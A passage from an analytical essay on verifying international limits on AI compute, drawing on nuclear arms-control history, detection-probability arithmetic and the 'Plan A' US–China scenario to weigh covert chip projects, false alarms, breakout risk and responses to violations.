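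| Giving a declared model a banned ability | The model's behaviour in tests | Abilities it does not show | Warhead in a satellite |
| Doing banned research at a declared organisation | Staff, code and large experiments | Ideas, and work done elsewhere | None |
| Putting a banned model in a weapon | The weapon | Its software, which can change | Warhead in a satellite |
| Running a copied model in secret | Perhaps a few missing chips | The site and the work | Undiscovered object on the seabed |
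| Doing automated research in secret | Perhaps a few missing chips | The site, the work and the result | Undiscovered object on the seabed |

A dangerous AI model is harder to recognise than a warhead, which an inspector with the right detector could identify by its neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty used neutron measurements to tell the banned SS-20 from the identical-looking SS-25, and that AI has no equivalent measurement. A dangerous model and a harmless one of the same design can have the same number of weights and run on the same chips.

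In another respect, the comparison makes AI bans look too hard to verify. A hash can show that two copies of a model are identical, so inspectors would need to test only one of them. They could also test a model in a neutral data centre for months, which nobody could do with a bomb in orbit. Both advantages depend on the owner submitting the model it actually uses.

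## How much chance of detection is enough

None of the checks on chips, data centres and models would catch every violation, and no arms agreement has ever had checks that would. Governments therefore have to decide which violations they must catch, how soon, and how they would respond.

### A violation large enough to matter

In early 1963 the disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union over a ban on all nuclear tests came down to how many on-site inspections each would accept in a year, as Daley recalls in *Proving the Negative* (2026). The Soviet Union offered two or three, and the United States wanted at least seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal.

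Whether three or seven inspections were enough depended on how far seismometers could narrow the search and on how many secret tests a state would need to gain a military advantage. Suppose instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 3 per cent chance of visiting the right place with three inspections and a 7 per cent chance with seven.

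American officials later called their standard adequate verification. Defending a treaty on long-range missiles in 1979, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Senate that the United States had to catch only evasions large enough to pose a significant risk, and to catch them in time to respond. The Reagan administration thought "adequate" sounded weak and demanded "effective" verification. But the negotiator Paul Nitze defined that term similarly in 1988, as finding a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefit. American officials had applied much the same test to the Outer Space Treaty in 1966, when they decided that one bomb in orbit would not upset the strategic balance.

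The standard is easy to manipulate, because a government that wants a treaty can call small violations insignificant and an opponent can call them all dangerous. Nuclear inspectors have reduced this problem by setting numerical standards in advance.

### Eight kilograms and one month

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. It also sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should discover that such an amount is missing, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

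| Material | Significant quantity | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

From these figures, the agency can work out how many containers to open and how often to visit. For the most sensitive material, it has typically aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, and it keeps the false-alarm rate of its statistical tests to 5 per cent or less.

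The numbers are open to criticism. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and in 1995 two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that skilled designers could make a small bomb with about one kilogram. The IAEA also estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so an inspector who met the one-month goal might still arrive too late. At a large plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

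### A significant quantity of compute

For AI, the closest equivalent to a significant quantity would be the smallest hidden stock of chips that could produce a dangerous model within some period, such as a year. The equivalent of the time needed to make a bomb would be the time those chips needed for training. An agreement would meet the standard of adequate verification if:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < time to produce the dangerous model

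Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the loosest limit proposed so far. A state with 100,000 hidden H100s would need about 290 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If the verifier took six months to find the site and a month to confirm what it was, and the other parties took two months to agree on a response, they would have about three weeks to spare. With a million H100s, the state would finish in 29 days, long before the verifier found the site. With 10,000, it would need about eight years, which leaves plenty of time unless better algorithms shorten the work.

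They probably would. Apart from improvements in design, eight kilograms of plutonium will make no more bombs in ten years than it does now, but the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If it fell by two-thirds each year, a significant quantity of 100,000 H100s would shrink to about 11,000 in two years. A state can also use the same chips for successive training runs and copy each finished model, so a small diversion keeps producing results until somebody finds it.

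The total stock of chips also matters. To rule out a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a verifier has to account for 99.5 per cent of the world's chips if the total is 20 million H100-equivalents, and 99.95 per cent if it is 200 million. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a 2026 post by an author of a scenario about a US–China agreement, notes that verification becomes harder in this way as countries build more chips.

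### Combining several weak methods

A verifier can combine methods that are individually unreliable. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them finds a covert project is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Each *p* is one method's chance of success over the same period. Suppose chip accounting, satellite searches and informants each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing the project in a year. The chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so the verifier has a 66 per cent chance of finding it in the first year. Over two years, the chance rises to 88 per cent.

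A yearly figure can overstate the chance of detecting a project that takes less than a year. At the same rate of discovery, the three methods would have a 57 per cent chance of finding a 290-day project before it finished, but only an 8 per cent chance of finding a 29-day one. A larger project should be easier to find, which would raise those odds, but it would also finish sooner.

The formula also assumes that escaping one method doesn't make a project more likely to escape the others. In practice, the methods tend to miss the same projects. A state might take chips from a domestic factory that kept false records and put them in an existing military base, where heavy power equipment looks normal in satellite images and the staff have been vetted for loyalty.

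Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the project is hidden so well that no method can find it. To keep each method's overall chance of detection at 30 per cent, its chance of finding a project that is not so well hidden must be 37.5 per cent. The combined figure then falls from 66 to 60 per cent in the first year and from 88 to 75 per cent over two years. It can never pass 80 per cent, however long the search goes on. Under the simple formula, a verifier that had found nothing for five years could be almost certain that no project existed, but if the methods share blind spots, there might still be a project that none of them can find.

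A fourth method is therefore most useful if it fails for different reasons from the first three. For example, an analyst could compare a company's published research with its declared compute without knowing where the chips were, which would add much more than another satellite. Verifiers could estimate how much the methods' failures overlap by having a friendly government hide a practice cluster and seeing which methods missed it, though a friendly government may not hide things as well as a hostile one.

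### The cost of false alarms

Making a detector more sensitive usually makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose inspectors test 100 declared data centres every day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the rate that Kimpson and colleagues set for their longer test of power readings:

100 sites × 365 days × 0.001 = 36.5 false alarms a year

Innocent operators would have to explain these roughly 37 alarms. About three in ten compliant sites would have at least one in a year. If a team of inspectors took five days to resolve each alarm, the false ones alone would occupy the team for about half the year.

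The larger danger is that inspectors stop taking alarms seriously. If one site cheated during the year and set off an alarm, that alarm would be one of 38, and the earlier explanations would make another cooling fault or software update sound plausible. A dishonest operator could encourage this by causing harmless alarms for several months before starting to cheat.

Requiring alarms on two days in a row would cut false alarms to an average of about one every 27 years if the errors were independent. They often wouldn't be, because a faulty cooling system can distort the readings for a week. Inspectors would do better to follow an alarm with a different kind of test, such as repeating some of the declared work. This takes time, but a day's delay matters little when a violator needs months to benefit.

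Even a detector with an excellent record may not persuade governments to act. In September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean between Africa and Antarctica, the pattern an atmospheric nuclear explosion makes. Vela satellites had recorded 41 such flashes before, all from nuclear tests. But other instruments did not clearly confirm this one, and a White House panel concluded in 1980 that it was probably not a nuclear explosion. Many intelligence analysts disagreed, and no government faced any penalty. A nuclear explosion would have meant a diplomatic crisis for the United States, which may have made the innocent explanation more attractive.

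### How large a covert project might be

The most detailed recent attempt to quantify a hidden AI project accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both countries can audit, and to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this Plan A. The scenario assumes that the American government has unusually good judgement, but that other countries may try to cheat.

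The group behind Plan A thinks the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. Most chips are in huge data centres, and makers' sales records would lead to many of the others. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare.

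The remaining 1.5 per cent is close to a worst case. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the group's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could hide about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute, with an 80 per cent range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. The estimate is for a diversion that begins a year before the deal and leaves the United States without unambiguous evidence. The post assumes that an American project could hide about as much, though the group studied that case less closely.

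The world has about 20 million H100-equivalents today. Hiding 0.5 per cent of them would give a covert project about 100,000, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days, while 1.5 per cent would give it about 300,000 and cut the time to about 96 days. By the time of the scenario's agreement, the world has about ten times as many chips, and the number hidden would grow with the total. In the branch where China cheats, its covert project has around 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

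The group considers this tolerable because the declared projects would have so much more compute. A reply to a critic under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* estimates that a competent covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. Alexander reports that a project with the full 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Five counterintuitive insights* is less confident, and estimates a risk of about 20 per cent that a covert project overtakes the deal or is on course to.

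Chip smuggling is a rough real-world comparison. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of today's world stock and twice the worst case for Plan A. Those chips were presumably spread among many buyers, and no treaty required anyone to declare them. Even so, the comparison suggests that 0.5 per cent is an estimate for a well-run agreement, which the scenario assumes. Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, says in *Plan A*, a list of topics for further work, that the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

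The model includes only chips outside the declared data centres, but some of the compute inside those centres could also be misused. In November, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that companies log every job and publish how much of their compute goes into making models more capable. They concluded that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, a 6 per cent error would be 60,000 of them, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 16 months. Unless the audits improved, more forbidden work could go undetected at declared sites than at hidden ones.

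### How far the algorithms spread

A covert project's progress depends on its algorithms as well as its chips. Plan A would make nearly all AI research public so that companies and governments could check one another's safety decisions, but a secret team could read the same papers. Plan A accepts this risk and would slow the development of new algorithms, letting AI improve mainly through more compute, because inspectors can guard chips but can't stop a secret team from using published ideas.

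*Five counterintuitive insights* estimates how much progress a covert project could use under three levels of secrecy. It assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and half from the compute spent on training, which a thief could obtain only by stealing the finished weights:

usable share = ½ × share of algorithms and data leaked + ½ × share of weights leaked

| Policy | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Progress a covert project could use |
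|---|---|---|---|
| Publish all training code and algorithms | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Let selected auditors see them and report on safety | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Keep them secret from nearly everyone | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The post labels the figures for algorithms as the share defended, but its totals add up only if they are the share leaked. All the figures are one author's judgement. Full publication would give a covert project more than five times as much as full secrecy would, but the post estimates that it would also give the public 90 per cent of the information relevant to safety decisions, while full secrecy would give the public none.

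One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that free publication could lead somebody to an algorithm that needs only modest hardware. A hidden stock of 0.5 per cent would then be more than enough. The group replied that its plan includes significant limits on algorithmic progress and would steer companies towards improvements that do not spread easily, such as ones that work only at a large scale. These measures help against gradual improvement but offer less protection against a single discovery that changes how much compute matters, and nobody can estimate the chance of such a discovery from past chip sales.

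### A sudden breakout from permitted chips

The scenario's large declared stock creates a different risk. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that a state or company could secretly use its permitted chips to race ahead, and that if the deal collapsed, an open race would be much faster than one today. The "dry tinder" is the unused potential that builds up during the agreement as countries add chips and researchers publish algorithms that nobody is allowed to use.

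Davidson is concerned with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research, produce better systems and so speed up the research further. He takes the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make this about five times faster:

speed-up = 5ⁿ, where *n* is the number of tenfold increases

In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An explosion would therefore be 25 times faster after a breakdown in 2033 than after one in 2030, and about 600 times faster after a breakdown in 2040. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. No system of inspection and diplomacy could respond in that time.

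A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubted the arithmetic because some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment takes a week, more chips allow more experiments but do not make that one finish sooner. This is a good reason to doubt the figure of 600, but a breakout could be dangerous at a fraction of that speed.

The scenario acknowledges that the build-up could leave the world worse off than if it had never slowed down. To address this risk, it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its in Canada. Neither country could defend its centres against the other, but each could destroy its own before they were captured. American chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from China, and Chinese chips would stop without messages from the United States. If the deal collapsed,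 both countries would fall back on smaller agreed reserves in "cold storage", in proportion to what each had before the deal.

Davidson doubts that this threat would work even if the technology worked. Detection might take days, during which the violator could copy its new model elsewhere. The other government would then have to choose between destroying both countries' data centres, at enormous cost to its own economy, and joining the race. China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because by 2040 it would have 20 per cent of the world's compute to America's 35 per cent, but the reserves would leave it with 8 per cent to America's 80.

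One of his possible fixes is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb a data centre without human approval when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but also the chance to explain a false alarm. A system that produced 37 false alarms a year could not be used this way, and even one in a century might be too many.

He leans towards freezing the number of chips at first and letting algorithms improve slowly, since governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy them. This would slow a sudden breakout but help covert projects, which could use leaked algorithms. It would also reduce the lead that makes a small hidden stock tolerable, so an agreement with few declared chips has to be stricter about missing ones.

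### What happens after detection

In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé pointed out that a government deciding whether to cheat would look beyond the chance of getting caught, to what the other side would do afterwards. If *p* is the chance of detection in time, *r* the chance that others respond effectively, *G* what the cheat gains by succeeding and *L* what it loses if they respond, then cheating does not pay when:

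*p* × *r* ≥ *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If the gain and the loss are equal, *p* × *r* has to be at least 50 per cent. A verifier with a 66 per cent chance of detection would then need the other parties to respond at least three times in four. If they responded only half the time, detection would have to be certain. If the loss were a fifth of the gain, the threshold would be 83 per cent, which that verifier could not reach even if the other parties always responded.

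North Korea's nuclear programme shows how little detection can achieve by itself. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency reported this to the Security Council the next year, and an agreement with the United States froze the main plutonium plant from 1994. But the freeze broke down, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors' finding.

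The response to a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, worked better. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, and its position far inside the country broke a 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to demolish it. The Americans could wait six years because the radar was unfinished and one radar would not have changed the military balance much.

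Sanctions would probably be too slow to stop a training run that takes months, though the threat of them might deter it. Suspending trade in chips would stop a violator from expanding, but a covert project already has the chips it needs, and China makes some of its own. A state could resume the race without anyone's approval, but that threat is weaker against the leader than against a state that expects to lose, and carrying it out brings back the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would not accept a deal that left it permanently in second place. If so, a penalty that threatens the trailing state more than the leader might also be hard to negotiate.

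Plan A is vague about who would choose among such responses. The critical post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* faults the plan for explaining in detail how governments would see each other's compute but giving them no procedures for making decisions. A slow decision would matter less in a case like Krasnoyarsk than in a breakout that takes days.

Governments can also prepare for a violation they fail to stop. Alongside the space ban, the United States kept nuclear-armed interceptors, such as those of Program 437, and built satellites to warn of an attack. Its best protection was its missiles in silos and submarines, which a few orbital bombs could not destroy. An undetected violation would have been dangerous, but the Soviet Union could not have used it to disarm the United States.

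The cold-storage reserves in Plan A are meant to do something similar by leaving each country able to build advanced AI after the agreement fails. They would protect a country only if it could catch up before the violator used its lead. Other hedges, such as securing computer networks and military command systems against AI-assisted attack, do not depend on catching up. They would help even if nobody detected the violation, and a government could start on them without a treaty.
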